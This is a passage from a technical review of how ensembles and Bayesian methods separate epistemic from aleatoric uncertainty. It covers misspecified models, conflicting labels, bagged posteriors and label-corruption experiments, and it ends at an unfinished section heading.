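People who use these estimates can reply that they seldom need the number itself. They can choose which images to label, or which predictions to send to a human, as long as inputs with higher estimates deserve more attention. The experiments by Fellaji and colleagues give this reply some support. The table compares ordinary ensembles with conflictual ones, averaged over all network and data set sizes. Detection is the chance that an unfamiliar image gets a higher epistemic estimate than a familiar one, or that a misclassified image gets a higher estimate than a correctly classified one. Guessing would score 50%.

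| Training images | Ensemble | Average epistemic estimate | Detection of unfamiliar images | Detection of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 0.014 | 88.3% | 93.4% |
| MNIST | Conflictual | 0.245 | 86.2% | 93.2% |
| SVHN | Ordinary | 0.079 | 77.2% | 82.6% |
| SVHN | Conflictual | 0.427 | 78.2% | 78.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 0.102 | 69.1% | 74.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Conflictual | 0.507 | 74.2% | 74.1% |

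The average estimates differ by factors of 5 to 17, while the detection rates differ by at most about five percentage points. Ordinary ensembles violated the expectation about model size almost everywhere but still ranked mistakes well.

Further support comes from active learning, where Bickford Smith and colleagues compared choosing examples by mutual information with choosing them by total entropy. Total entropy was usually the better estimate of the long-run fall in uncertainty, but choosing by mutual information led to more accurate models. They suggest that mutual information tracks what the next label will reveal about the parameters, which is what matters when a program picks one example at a time.

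The reply is weaker for conflicting data. Mutual information ranks an input low once the ensemble's members have settled on even odds. This saves effort if the labels are random, but if they came from two radiologists, the program skips an image for which someone should check who gave each label. A high rank also leaves open whether to collect more data of the same kind or data from elsewhere. Ranking also requires the errors in the estimates to be similar across inputs. This holds in Young's linear model, where the starting scale multiplies every variance by the same factor, but not when a network fits some regions badly and its bias there is counted as noise.

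## What a misspecified model does with conflicting data

Whether conflicting data raises the epistemic estimate depends on what the model can represent and on which examples each copy of it trains on. For example, suppose a single input has 100 recorded targets, fifty of +1 and fifty of −1, and an analyst fits them with a Gaussian of mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A Gaussian has one peak, so the model is misspecified: no choice of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ can reproduce data split between two values.

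### Four fits to the same hundred targets

The usual procedure is to learn both $\mu$ and $\sigma$. Apart from a constant, the negative log-likelihood of the targets is

$$100\ln\sigma+\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i(y_i-\mu)^2,\qquad \sum_i(y_i-\mu)^2=50(1-\mu)^2+50(1+\mu)^2=100+100\mu^2.$$

It is lowest at $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=1$. With $\sigma$ fixed at 1 and a flat prior, the posterior for $\mu$ is proportional to $e^{-50\mu^2}$, a Gaussian with variance 1/100. The aleatoric standard deviation is therefore 1 and the epistemic standard deviation is 0.1, as the standard view predicts.

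Now suppose the analyst fixes the noise at $\sigma=0.1$, perhaps because the instrument's manual gives that figure. The posterior becomes

$$p(\mu\mid D)\propto\exp\!\Big(-\frac{100+100\mu^2}{2\times 0.01}\Big)=e^{-5000}\,e^{-5000\mu^2}.$$

The conflict affects only the factor $e^{-5000}$, which cancels when the posterior is normalized. The resulting posterior is a Gaussian with variance 1/10,000 and standard deviation 0.01, the same as if all hundred targets were 0. Neither uncertainty estimate reflects the conflict, although every target lies ten standard deviations from the prediction. The loss does reflect it, at 48.6 nats per target compared with 1.4 when the noise is learned. Networks trained on plain squared error have the same problem, because squared error is the Gaussian loss with a fixed variance.

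The analyst could also keep the fixed-noise model and refit it on bootstrap resamples, each consisting of 100 targets drawn with replacement from the original 100. Each fitted mean is the average of its resample. A single draw is +1 or −1 with equal probability and has variance 1, so the average of 100 draws has variance 1/100. The refitted means therefore have a standard deviation of 0.1, ten times the posterior's.

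Finally, suppose all the +1 readings came from one instrument and all the −1 readings from another, and the analyst trains half the members of an ensemble on each instrument's readings. Half the members then predict +1 and half predict −1, so their spread is 1. Each member's learned noise falls to zero, or to the minimum the software allows, because its targets are all the same. A million more readings from these instruments would change neither the spread nor the learned noise.

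| Fit | Aleatoric s.d. | Epistemic s.d., 100 targets | Epistemic s.d., 10,000 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise learned | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Noise fixed at 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Noise fixed at 0.1, refitted on resamples | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Each member trained on one instrument | about 0 | 1 | 1 |

The targets have a variance of 1. Nearly all of it appears in the aleatoric estimate when the noise is learned, and all of it appears in the epistemic estimate when models are trained on separate instruments. When the noise is fixed, the aleatoric and epistemic estimates sum to 0.01 for the posterior and 0.02 for the refits, so at least 98% of the variance is missing in both cases.

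### Why the posterior is ten times too narrow

By the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, when a model is correct and there are many independent examples, the posterior is close to a Gaussian centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate. Its width matches how much that estimate would vary across repeats of the study with new data, so people can read the width as a margin of error. An interval holding 95% of the posterior will contain the true parameter in about 95% of studies.

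Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved that when no parameter value gives the true distribution, the posterior still shrinks to a point $\theta^*$, the value whose distribution has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true one. The posterior is still nearly Gaussian and has the right centre, but it may have the wrong width.

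To see why, write $\ell(\theta)=\ln p(y\mid\theta)$ for a single example and define

$$V=-\mathbb{E}\big[\ell''(\theta^*)\big],\qquad D=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell'(\theta^*)^2\big].$$

$V$ is how sharply the average log-likelihood curves at its peak. $D$ is how strongly individual examples push the estimate away from $\theta^*$, in either direction. For $n$ examples,

$$\text{posterior variance}\approx\frac{1}{nV},\qquad \text{variance over repeated studies}\approx\frac{D}{nV^2}.$$

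With several parameters, $V$ and $D$ are matrices, and the variance over repeated studies is $V^{-1}DV^{-1}/n$. Statisticians call this the sandwich variance because $D$ sits between two copies of $V^{-1}$. If the model is correct, $D=V$ and the two variances both equal $V^{-1}/n$.

Conflict among the targets raises $D$, but the width of the posterior depends only on $V$. For a Gaussian with noise fixed at 0.1, the second derivative is $-1/0.01$ whatever the targets are, so $V=100$. The first derivative is $(y-\mu)/0.01$, which is +100 or −100 for the targets in the example, so $D=10{,}000$. The posterior variance is $1/(100\times100)=0.0001$ and the sandwich variance is $10{,}000/(100\times100^2)=0.01$. Their square roots are the 0.01 and 0.1 in the table. Bootstrap refits give the larger number because resampling approximates repeating the study.

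If the targets are independent draws with even odds, the true mean is 0, and the 95% interval extends 0.0196 to each side of the sample mean. The interval contains 0 only when a sample has exactly fifty targets of each sign, which happens in about 8% of samples rather than 95%. According to *Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (2022), no unbiased estimator can have a variance below the sandwich variance when the true model is unknown, so a better estimator would not help.

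The width can also be wrong in the other direction. In an example from Kleijn and van der Vaart, the model fixes the noise at 1 while the data have standard deviation $\sigma$. The interval is too narrow by a factor of $\sigma$ when $\sigma$ exceeds 1, and too wide when $\sigma$ is below 1. If the analyst had fixed the noise at 10, the posterior standard deviation would have been 1, the same as the spread of the members trained on separate instruments. A hundred identical targets would have given the same figure, so it would not reflect the conflict, even though it would look like conflict appearing as epistemic uncertainty.

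Learning the noise level avoids the problem here, even though the Gaussian shape is still wrong. With $\sigma=1$, both $V$ and $D$ equal 1, so the posterior for the mean has the right width. A misspecified model can give a correct epistemic estimate for one quantity if it gets the relevant part of the distribution right.

### A fair coin and two biased models

The theorem assumes that one parameter value is closest to the truth. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, studied what happens when two are equally close. Someone tosses a fair coin but considers only two models, in which heads has probability 0.4 or 0.6. Both are wrong by the same amount. Starting from even odds, after $h$ heads and $t$ tails the posterior odds are

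$$\frac{P(0.6\mid D)}{P(0.4\mid D)}=\frac{0.6^h\,0.4^t}{0.4^h\,0.6^t}=1.5^{\,h-t}.$$

Twelve more heads than tails are enough for odds of 130 to 1. In a thousand tosses of a fair coin, the difference is typically around $\sqrt{1000}\approx32$, which gives odds of more than 400,000 to 1. The posterior therefore becomes nearly certain of one model, and chance decides which. Yang and Zhu calculated how often both models keep a probability between 1% and 99%:

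| Tosses | Share of data sets with a moderate posterior |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 27.2% |
| 10,000 | 8.8% |
| 100,000 | 2.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9% |

In the coin calculation with a uniform prior, contradictory tosses made the posterior settle on 0.5. This model excludes 0.5, so the posterior settles on a wrong value with the same confidence. The mutual information is 0.020 nats when heads and tails tie exactly, and it goes to zero as the difference between their counts grows.

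Models that allow only confident answers make this more extreme. Suppose the only candidates are 0.01 and 0.99, as in the ensemble with five members on each side. With fifty labels of each class, the posterior gives each candidate probability one half, and the mutual information is 0.637. If one label changes, making the count 51 to 49, the odds become $99^2$, or about 9,800 to 1, and the mutual information falls below 0.001. An exact posterior over these two candidates turns the conflict into epistemic uncertainty only at a tie.

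When one model is slightly better than the other, the problem persists until the data set is very large. Yang and Zhu compared models with heads probabilities of 0.42 and 0.6, and the worse model received a posterior probability above 99% in 14.8% of data sets of 1,000 tosses. This rate was above 1% for every sample size from 36 to 11,611 tosses.

They also considered the posterior probability that the mean is positive when the true mean is 0. This probability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 if the model's noise level is correct, but tends to be close to 0 or 1 if the noise level is too low. In the extreme case of the hundred targets with noise fixed at 0.1, the posterior would put more than 99% probability on one sign in about 76% of samples drawn with even odds, even though the true mean is exactly zero.

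Yang and Zhu encountered this problem in evolutionary biology, where Bayesian analyses of DNA often give a family tree a probability close to 100%. One early analysis gave a tree of five ape species a probability of 0.9999 from 739 DNA sites. Different assumptions about how the sequences evolve can produce conflicting trees from the same data, each with very strong support.

*Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox* (2018) treats the coin example as evidence of an unattractive feature of Bayesian inference in science. A Bayesian can fairly reply that the problem comes from leaving out the fair-coin hypothesis. That hypothesis is easy to add, but nobody can list and add the ones missing from a neural network fitted to images.

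### Averaging posteriors over resampled data

In *Robust Inference and Model Criticism Using Bagged Posteriors*, Huggins and Miller (2019) propose BayesBag, a method that works without the missing hypothesis. It draws many bootstrap data sets, computes the ordinary posterior for each, and averages these posteriors. It uses the same algorithm that computes the original posterior, but runs it many times.

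With 516 heads and 484 tails in 1,000 tosses, the ordinary posterior puts almost all its weight on a heads probability of 0.6. Across the resamples, heads minus tails has a mean of about 32 and a standard deviation of about 32, so about 16% of the resamples have more tails than heads. Most of those give a posterior with almost all its weight on 0.4. Averaging the posteriors from all the resamples gives 0.6 a probability of about 0.84.

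When two models are equally wrong, the bagged probability of each still varies from one data set to another, roughly evenly between 0 and 1. But it exceeds 99% for one of the models in only about 2% of data sets of this size, compared with 73% for the ordinary posterior. Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, tested the method on choosing variables for a regression and on family trees of species. They found that it gave more reproducible results when every model was wrong, and slightly more cautious ones when a model was right.

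For the hundred targets, the bagged variance is the average posterior variance plus the variance of the posterior means over resamples. With the noise fixed at 0.1,

$$0.0001+0.01=0.0101,$$

which gives a standard deviation of 0.1005, almost exactly what the sandwich formula requires. With learned noise the same sum is about $0.01+0.01=0.02$, so the standard deviation is 0.14 instead of 0.1. Bagging a posterior that already has the right width thus roughly doubles its variance, which explains the caution. A much larger increase is a warning sign, and in the fixed-noise fit the variance grows by a factor of 101. Huggins and Miller also use bagging to diagnose misspecification.

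Huggins and Miller (2023), in *Reproducible Parameter Inference Using Bagged Posteriors*, judge intervals by whether two studies of the same thing give overlapping results. Suppose two laboratories each collect 100 fresh targets with even odds and fix the noise at 0.1. Their ordinary 95% intervals would overlap in only about 17% of cases, so the laboratories would usually report confident but contradictory results. Bagged intervals would overlap in over 99% of cases. *Variational bagging* (2025) combines bagging with variational inference.

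Bagging estimates the sampling error of the average, not the distance between the conflicting targets. Its spread of 0.1 would fall to 0.01 with 10,000 targets, because every resample contains both kinds of target in nearly equal numbers. Resampling single targets also treats them as independent. If the analyst knew which instrument produced each reading, it would be more appropriate to resample whole instruments. Two draws with replacement would give a mean of 1 a quarter of the time, −1 a quarter of the time, and 0 otherwise. The standard deviation of these means is 0.71, and more readings from the same instruments would not reduce it.

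### How uneven noise becomes disagreement

Fixed noise that is too low makes the epistemic estimate too small, but Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found a case in which disagreement persists in a Bayesian posterior when it should disappear. They flipped a fair coin for each data point. On heads, they drew $x$ uniformly from −1 to 1 and set $y$ to Gaussian noise around 0. On tails, they recorded the point $(0,0)$. The true average of $y$ is 0 everywhere, and about half the points lie exactly on the line $y = 0$.

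The models were polynomials of degree 0 to 50, each with a single noise level for all inputs. That assumption is wrong because half the points have no noise. The best available model is still the simplest, a flat line at 0 whose noise variance is half that of the noisy points. It predicts the average exactly, and the prior gives it plenty of weight.

As the sample grew, the posterior instead moved to polynomials of higher and higher degree, which fitted the noise and predicted badly. When Grünwald and van Ommen removed the points that lay exactly on the correct line, ordinary Bayesian fitting worked well.

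This happens because an average over models can have properties that none of the models has. No single polynomial with one noise level can be exact at zero and noisy elsewhere. But averaging many wiggly polynomials that pass close to $(0,0)$ and disagree away from it gives a prediction that is narrow at zero and wide elsewhere. This average has a lower log loss than the flat line, so a posterior that keeps the wiggly curves predicts the distribution of $y$ better but estimates the mean less accurately. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression.

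The difference in noise between inputs had thus become a disagreement between models. This is the clearest support in the Bayesian literature for the claim that a misspecified model can turn aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic spread. Grünwald and van Ommen showed by simulation that the effect can occur, and they say that its frequency in real data needs further study. In a variant with one large model of fixed size, the posterior eventually converged to the flat line, but it needed far more data than a correct model would. The targets at $x=0$ do not contradict one another, so the experiment is about uneven noise, not conflicting labels as such.

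Their remedy raises the likelihood to a power $\eta$ below 1, so that the data count for less relative to the prior:

$$p_\eta(\theta\mid D)\propto p(\theta)\prod_i p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta)^{\eta}.$$

A procedure called SafeBayes chooses $\eta$ by how well the posterior predicts each successive data point. For 100 points from the experiment, it chose about 0.4, and the overfitting largely disappeared. Lowering $\eta$ would also repair the fixed-noise fit to the hundred targets. The posterior variance there becomes $0.01/(100\eta)$, so $\eta=0.01$ gives the correct standard deviation of 0.1.

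### What ensembles of networks leave out

Most ensembles of networks are unlike any of the fits that produced spread, because their members train on the same data and differ only in the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the examples. If the members were trained on the hundred targets with squared error, they would all output 0. The spread would then be zero, although the average of a hundred such targets has an error of 0.1.

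Huang, Lam and Zhang (2021), in *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, separate the two sources of variation. Let $h$ be a network's prediction, $D_n$ the training data and $\gamma$ the seed. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(h)=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_{D_n}\big(\mathbb{E}_\gamma[h]\big)}_{\text{data variability}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{D_n}\big[\mathrm{Var}_\gamma(h)\big]}_{\text{procedural variability}}.$$

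Averaging $m$ networks divides the procedural part by $m$ and leaves the data part unchanged. A very large ensemble therefore gives a stable answer, but that answer still depends on which examples happened to be in the training set.

Huang and colleagues suggest splitting the data into a few batches and training a network on each, which takes about as much computation as an ordinary ensemble. If the hundred targets are split randomly into ten batches of ten, the batch means have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{10}=0.32$. Dividing by $\sqrt{10}$ gives 0.1, the correct standard error for the mean of all hundred. If each batch instead holds the readings of one instrument, the batch means are +1 and −1. Whether the split reveals the conflict therefore depends on how the analyst forms the batches.

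Jiménez and colleagues measured how much of the variation common methods capture on the oscillating curve that their ensembles had smoothed over. As a reference, they drew 20 data sets from the known process and trained ten networks on each. The table gives their averages over the test inputs for the reference and four methods. The error of the aleatoric estimate is the average gap between the estimated and true standard deviation of the noise.

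| Method | Epistemic variance, 100 points | Epistemic variance, 500 points | Error of aleatoric estimate, 100 points | Error of aleatoric estimate, 500 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.041 | 0.013 | 0.248 | 0.076 |
| Ensemble, different seeds | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.235 | 0.122 |
| Ensemble, bootstrap resamples | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.239 | 0.131 |
| Dropout sampling | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.334 | 0.163 |
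| Variational inference | 0.079 | 0.009 | 0.234 | 0.122 |

The ordinary ensemble's variance estimate was 17% of the reference variance with 100 points and 31% with 500. Jiménez and colleagues attribute the shortfall to data variability, which changing the random seed cannot reproduce. This can explain only part of the shortfall, because they also report that procedural variability was larger than data variability at almost every input. An ensemble that captured all the procedural variability would therefore have estimated more than half the total. Training length may also matter, because the reference networks trained for 500 epochs (passes through the data) at every sample size, while the ensemble members apparently trained for fewer when they had only 100 points.

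Bootstrap resampling, which worked well for the hundred targets, made no difference here. A Gaussian's fitted mean equals the average of its resample, but a regularised network trained for a limited time can produce much the same smooth curve from different resamples. The sandwich argument applies to models that reach the best fit to their data, and these networks evidently did not reach it.

The ensembles' predictions were also biased, and the spread among their members does not measure bias. With 100 data points, the ordinary ensemble's average bias was 0.147, larger than its epistemic standard deviation of 0.084. With 500 points, the figures were 0.100 and 0.063. More data made the members agree more closely even where they were wrong, and the aleatoric estimate stayed too high there. Jiménez and colleagues found the same problems in a large taxi dataset by splitting the training set into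 100 parts and training five networks on each.

A larger ensemble could not have revealed the bias, because all its members come from the same set of candidate functions. Kato, Tax and Loog, in *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification*, distinguish researchers who assume the set is large enough to contain the truth, those who overlook the question, and those who count the distance between the set and the truth as epistemic uncertainty. Only the last group would call the conflict hidden in the fixed-noise fit epistemic, and they could not measure it from the spread among fixed-noise Gaussians.

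The obvious remedy is a larger set of candidates that includes the old ones. This brings the best candidate closer to the truth but makes that candidate harder to find with the available data. Kato and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between bias and variance. For the hundred targets, a Gaussian with learned noise is enough to make the conflict visible, and a mixture of two Gaussians would reproduce it fully.

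### Memorised labels and forced choices

Now suppose the hundred targets belong to a hundred images that differ by a few pixels. A large network can memorise every target, predicting +1 for one image and −1 for a nearly identical one. On these training images, every member of an ensemble predicts the recorded target. The members agree and their learned noise is close to zero, so the conflict again appears in neither the epistemic nor the aleatoric estimate.

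When a new image lies between two memorised ones, the ensemble members have no target to reproduce, so each interpolates in its own way. Their predictions may differ, but not necessarily because the training labels conflict. Young's formula for the spread of linear models with more weights than examples does not include the labels, so contradictory labels would give these models exactly the same spread as consistent ones. Deep networks are not linear, and contradictory neighbours could well make their interpolation more sensitive to the seed, but this is not mathematically guaranteed.

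Training memorising networks on different bootstrap resamples can make them give different predictions even when the data set is large. Suppose a training set of 100 images contains two near-identical ones with targets +1 and −1. A bootstrap resample contains only the first with probability 0.23, only the second with probability 0.23, both with probability 0.40 and neither with probability 0.13. A memorising network trained on only one of the two will predict that image's target for a new image close to both. If the remaining networks predict about 0, the ensemble's standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.47}\approx0.68$. Unlike the spread across refits of a single Gaussian mean, this spread does not shrink as the data set grows, as long as the networks keep memorising and the nearest examples still have conflicting targets.

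This is one training procedure that makes conflicting data appear as epistemic uncertainty even when no one records the sources. The spread would be just as large if the labels of the two images came from coin tosses, so it can't be used to distinguish conflicting sources from random labels. Experiments with corrupted labels directly test whether networks memorise contradictory labels in practice.

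The type of output also matters. Some networks output only a choice, such as a class or an action, and receive a reward or penalty for it. If a coin lands heads 51% of the time, the best choice is always heads. Every well-trained ensemble member will choose heads, so the members will agree, just as they would for a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. Because the members don't output probabilities, the ensemble gives no estimate of aleatoric uncertainty either, and its output doesn't show that the odds are nearly even.

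Absolute error has a similar effect in regression. With 51 targets of +1 and 49 of −1, the prediction with the lowest absolute error is +1. With exactly fifty of each, the total error is

$$50(1-\mu)+50(1+\mu)=100$$

for every $\mu$ from −1 to 1. Training then has no reason to prefer one value, and the members stay wherever their seeds happened to leave them. As with the two confident coin models, an exact tie gives a large spread, and one changed label removes it.

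### Conflict without noise: potentials for atoms

In materials science, misspecification often accounts for nearly all of the uncertainty. Simulating how atoms move requires knowing the energy of each arrangement of atoms, which quantum-mechanical calculations give accurately but slowly. Researchers therefore fit a fast approximation, called an interatomic potential, to a large set of these calculations. The data is plentiful and has very little noise, because a well-converged calculation gives the same answer every time, but no setting of the potential's parameters reproduces all the calculated energies.

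The data conflict here because different arrangements of atoms require different values of the same coefficient, even though the calculations are correct. *Physics Informed Priors for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) notes that the posterior variance of Bayesian linear regression shrinks to zero in this setting as the training set grows. The potential's errors do not shrink with it. The fixed-noise fit shows the same behavior on a smaller scale.

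*Parameter uncertainties for imperfect surrogate models in the low-noise regime* (2024) offers a remedy. For each training point, it defines a pointwise optimal parameter set (POPS), which contains all parameter values that predict the point exactly. A distribution over parameters must give some probability to every one of these sets, or its expected log loss becomes infinite as the noise goes to zero. For example, predicting 0 for all of the hundred targets gives a log loss of 48.6 nats per target when the noise is 0.1, and about 5,000 when it is 0.01. For linear models the method takes little compute, because it can start from one overall fit and calculate a small correction for each training point.

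Under this requirement, the parameter set for a target of +1 is $\mu=1$, and the set for a target of −1 is $\mu=-1$. A distribution that weights the hundred training points equally puts half its probability on each value, so the spread is 1. The ensemble with one instrument per member had the same spread, but POPS reaches it without using the fact that there were two instruments.

The method can do so only because it assumes no noise. If each target came from a coin toss, POPS would produce the same spread of 1, all of it classed as parameter uncertainty. The assumption is reasonable for quantum calculations but not for labels on photographs or X-rays.

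The approach appears to work well in its intended setting. *Uncertainty Quantification for Misspecified Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2025) tested POPS ensembles on static, dynamic and kinetic properties of crystals and their defects. It reports that the ensembles estimated the errors well and bounded the worst cases, with little computation. The study also extended the method to a neural network by adding a linear correction to the network's output. Parameters that fit one training point exactly may still be physically unreasonable elsewhere, and the 2026 paper on physics-informed priors aims to exclude such parameters.

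### Conditions for each outcome

The same contradictory targets can therefore show up as noise, as disagreement, or not at all. The table lists the conditions the model and its training must meet in each case.

| Where the conflict appears | Conditions |
|---|---|
| In the aleatoric estimate | The network learns its own variance or class probabilities, it can match the average outcome near the input, and every member trains on all the sources |
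| In neither estimate | The noise level is fixed too low, or all members memorise the same labels, or the outputs are choices and one choice has a majority |
| In an epistemic estimate that shrinks with more data | Members train on random resamples, and each one reaches the best fit to its resample |
| In an epistemic estimate that does not shrink with more data of the same kind | Members train on different sources, or they memorise different resamples, or the method assumes zero noise and gives weight to parameters that fit each example exactly |
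| In disagreement between models, often with worse predictions | The noise model is wrong, and a mixture of poor functions imitates the real noise better than any single function can |

A standard deep ensemble with softmax outputs and pooled data meets the conditions for the aleatoric estimate if it learns the label frequencies. If it memorises the training labels instead, its members agree at the training inputs, and how much they disagree at nearby inputs depends on how each one interpolates.

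## What happens when training labels are corrupted on purpose

To study whether networks learn the frequencies of contradictory labels or memorise each label, researchers can replace some training labels at random and record both the epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty estimates on test data. Under the standard view, only the aleatoric estimate should rise.

### Two estimates that move together

The first doubts came from experiments without corrupted labels. In *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori (2022) compared four methods: dropout sampling, DropConnect (which zeroes random weights instead of whole units), ensembles of five networks, and Flipout (a form of variational inference). They expected all four to give the same aleatoric estimate, because noise is a property of the data, not the method.

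Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori trained the networks on 1,000 points from the curve $x\sin x$ between 0 and 10, with noise that grows with $x$, and tested them up to $x=15$. Beyond $x=10$, the ensemble and Flipout predicted constant noise, although the true noise keeps growing. They also tried a second loss, which gives more weight to points with high predicted variance. This loss changes how a network learns the noise, but it also changed the epistemic estimates, which rose outside the training range for the ensemble and fell for Flipout.

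They then trained classifiers on FER+, a set of face photographs, each labeled by ten annotators who chose from eight emotions. Flipout produced almost no epistemic uncertainty for the faces they examined, including some that it misclassified. The researchers suspect that this was caused by Flipout's technique for reducing the variance of its training updates. Another possible cause is that they had switched off the prior, which left nothing in the loss to keep the weights' distributions from narrowing. The evidence from faces is thin because it consists of only five images. It shows that the choice of method affects both the aleatoric and epistemic estimates, but not that noisy labels raise the epistemic estimate.

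In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh measured how closely estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty move together. They computed the entropy-based split for twelve methods on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and ranked the test images by each estimate. The rank correlation between the two estimates ranged from 0.78 to 0.99 across methods. On CIFAR-10 it was at least 0.88 for eleven of the twelve. They concluded that splitting one second-order distribution does not produce separate measures of noise and ignorance, and they suggest using two unrelated estimators instead. For example, the rank correlation was only 0.15 between the entropy of a single network and a measure of how far an image's internal representation lies from those of the training images.

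Some correlation between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is unavoidable, because ImageNet contains fewer of the images that people find ambiguous, so epistemic uncertainty is also higher for them. To measure this, Mucsányi and colleagues compared the networks' epistemic estimates with disagreement among human annotators, which they treated as the true aleatoric uncertainty. The rank correlation was at most 0.45, well below 0.78. However, annotator disagreement is a coarse measure with many ties, and almost every method's best estimate of it reached a rank correlation of only 0.37 to 0.46. The unavoidable correlation may therefore be higher than 0.45.

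### Why correlation alone does not show failure

De Jong and colleagues object to using this correlation as evidence at all. Let $U_a$ and $U_e$ be the true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty of an image, and let $u_a=\alpha U_a+\epsilon_a$ and $u_e=\beta U_e+\epsilon_e$ be good estimates of them, with positive $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and independent random errors. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(u_a,u_e)=\alpha\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(U_a,U_e).$$

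If noisy images also tend to be unfamiliar, perfect estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty must correlate. A correlation can also appear when the estimates are useless, for example because a method outputs total uncertainty for both.

The argument is correct, but it can explain a correlation of 0.78 between valid estimates only if the true uncertainties correlate at 0.78 or more. Random errors can only weaken a correlation, so under these assumptions the two estimates cannot correlate more strongly than the true uncertainties do. Nobody has shown that the uncertainties on ImageNet are this strongly correlated.

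De Jong and colleagues propose two conditions instead. Consistency means that each estimate rises with its own kind of uncertainty. Orthogonality means that the estimate does not respond to the other kind, except where the two kinds are correlated. A method that uses total uncertainty for both estimates is consistent but not orthogonal. Testing orthogonality requires an experiment that changes one kind of uncertainty while holding the other fixed.

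### Less data, then worse labels

De Jong and colleagues ran two experiments. In the first, they varied epistemic uncertainty by training on 1%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the data. In the second, they varied aleatoric uncertainty by shuffling the labels of 0% to 100% of the examples in steps of ten percentage points. They used the drop in accuracy as a proxy for the true uncertainty in each experiment and reported how strongly each uncertainty estimate correlated with it.

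The experiments used CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), a table of chemical measurements of wines, and brain recordings of people imagining one of four movements. They tested dropout sampling, DropConnect, Flipout and ensembles of ten networks on each dataset, usually with five repetitions. The image networks were small, with three convolutional layers.

They also compared two ways of computing the estimates. The first splits the entropy and uses mutual information as the epistemic estimate. The second, which Kendall and Gal introduced, gives each class a mean and a variance for its logit, the raw output before the softmax. The law of total variance then splits the variance of the logits into an aleatoric and an epistemic part. To turn either part into a single number, one draws logits from a Gaussian with the average mean and that part as the variance, applies the softmax,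 averages the resulting probabilities and takes their entropy.

The table shows how the epistemic estimate correlated with the loss of accuracy as the labels got worse. An orthogonal estimate would score 0.

| Data | Epistemic estimate | Dropout | DropConnect | Flipout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Logit variance | 0.975 | 0.996 | 0.725 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mutual information | 0.266 | 0.486 | 0.484 | 0.312 |
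| Fashion-MNIST | Logit variance | 0.991 | 0.997 | 0.931 | 0.994 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Mutual information | 0.258 | 0.649 | −0.604 | 0.561 |
| Wine | Logit variance | 0.965 | 0.976 | 0.988 | 0.972 |
| Wine | Mutual information | −0.873 | 0.614 | 0.916 | 0.700 |
| Brain recordings | Logit variance | 0.972 | 0.977 | 0.985 | 0.990 |
| Brain recordings | Mutual information | 0.947 | 0.915 | 0.926 | 0.932 |

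The logit-variance estimate rose with label noise in every case. On CIFAR-10, mutual information stayed nearly flat and fell when all the labels were random. This fall is expected, because when the labels are unrelated to the images, every member should predict that all ten classes are equally likely. The aleatoric estimate is then at its maximum, so the epistemic estimate must be zero. On the brain recordings, mutual information closely tracked the noise with all four methods.

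These correlations do not measure how large the changes were. An estimate that rises by 1% in a straight line has a correlation of 1, while one that doubles by the time half the labels are random and then returns to its starting value has a correlation of about 0. Since mutual information has to fall at full noise, it could have risen at moderate noise and still have a low correlation.

The aleatoric estimates mostly passed the consistency test, with correlations above 0.9 in nearly every case, but they also changed with the amount of data. In the ensembles, the entropy-based aleatoric estimate rose as the training set grew, and its correlation with the loss of accuracy was between −0.76 and −0.97. Wimmer and colleagues had seen the opposite on CIFAR-10. Training length probably explains much of the difference. De Jong and colleagues trained on small sets for proportionally more epochs, so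 networks with 1% of the data saw each example a hundred times as often and could easily become overconfident. When they kept the number of epochs fixed on a toy data set, the small sets instead produced aleatoric estimates that were too high.

De Jong and colleagues combine the four correlations into one score, the Uncertainty Disentanglement Error, which is their average distance from the ideal values of 1 and 0. Mutual information did better than logit variance in 15 of the 16 combinations of data and method. They report that it did better in all 16, but DropConnect on the brain recordings is an exception. The score also depends on settings unrelated to the data. With dropout sampling on CIFAR-10, it was lowest when dropout removed 60% of the units, a rate at which accuracy had begun to fall.

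### A formula that rises even when members agree

The logit-variance method fails partly because both of its uncertainty estimates depend on the average mean logits as well as on a variance. Suppose ten members all give two classes equal mean logits. They agree completely, so the epistemic variance is zero. But the softmax gives each class a probability of 0.5, and the method reports an epistemic uncertainty of 0.693 nats, the maximum for two classes. The mutual information for the same members is 0.

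Random labels pull the mean logits of different classes closer together, which raises the epistemic estimate whether or not the members disagree. A network can avoid this by keeping the means far apart and predicting a large variance to express the noise. Flipout must have kept the means far apart on the faces, because its entropy could not be near zero otherwise. But when labels are evenly split, a network with finite variances can predict even odds only if the means are equal. Correlations near 1 for this method are therefore poor evidence that conflicting labels make networks disagree.

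### ImageNet from scratch, and networks with a head start

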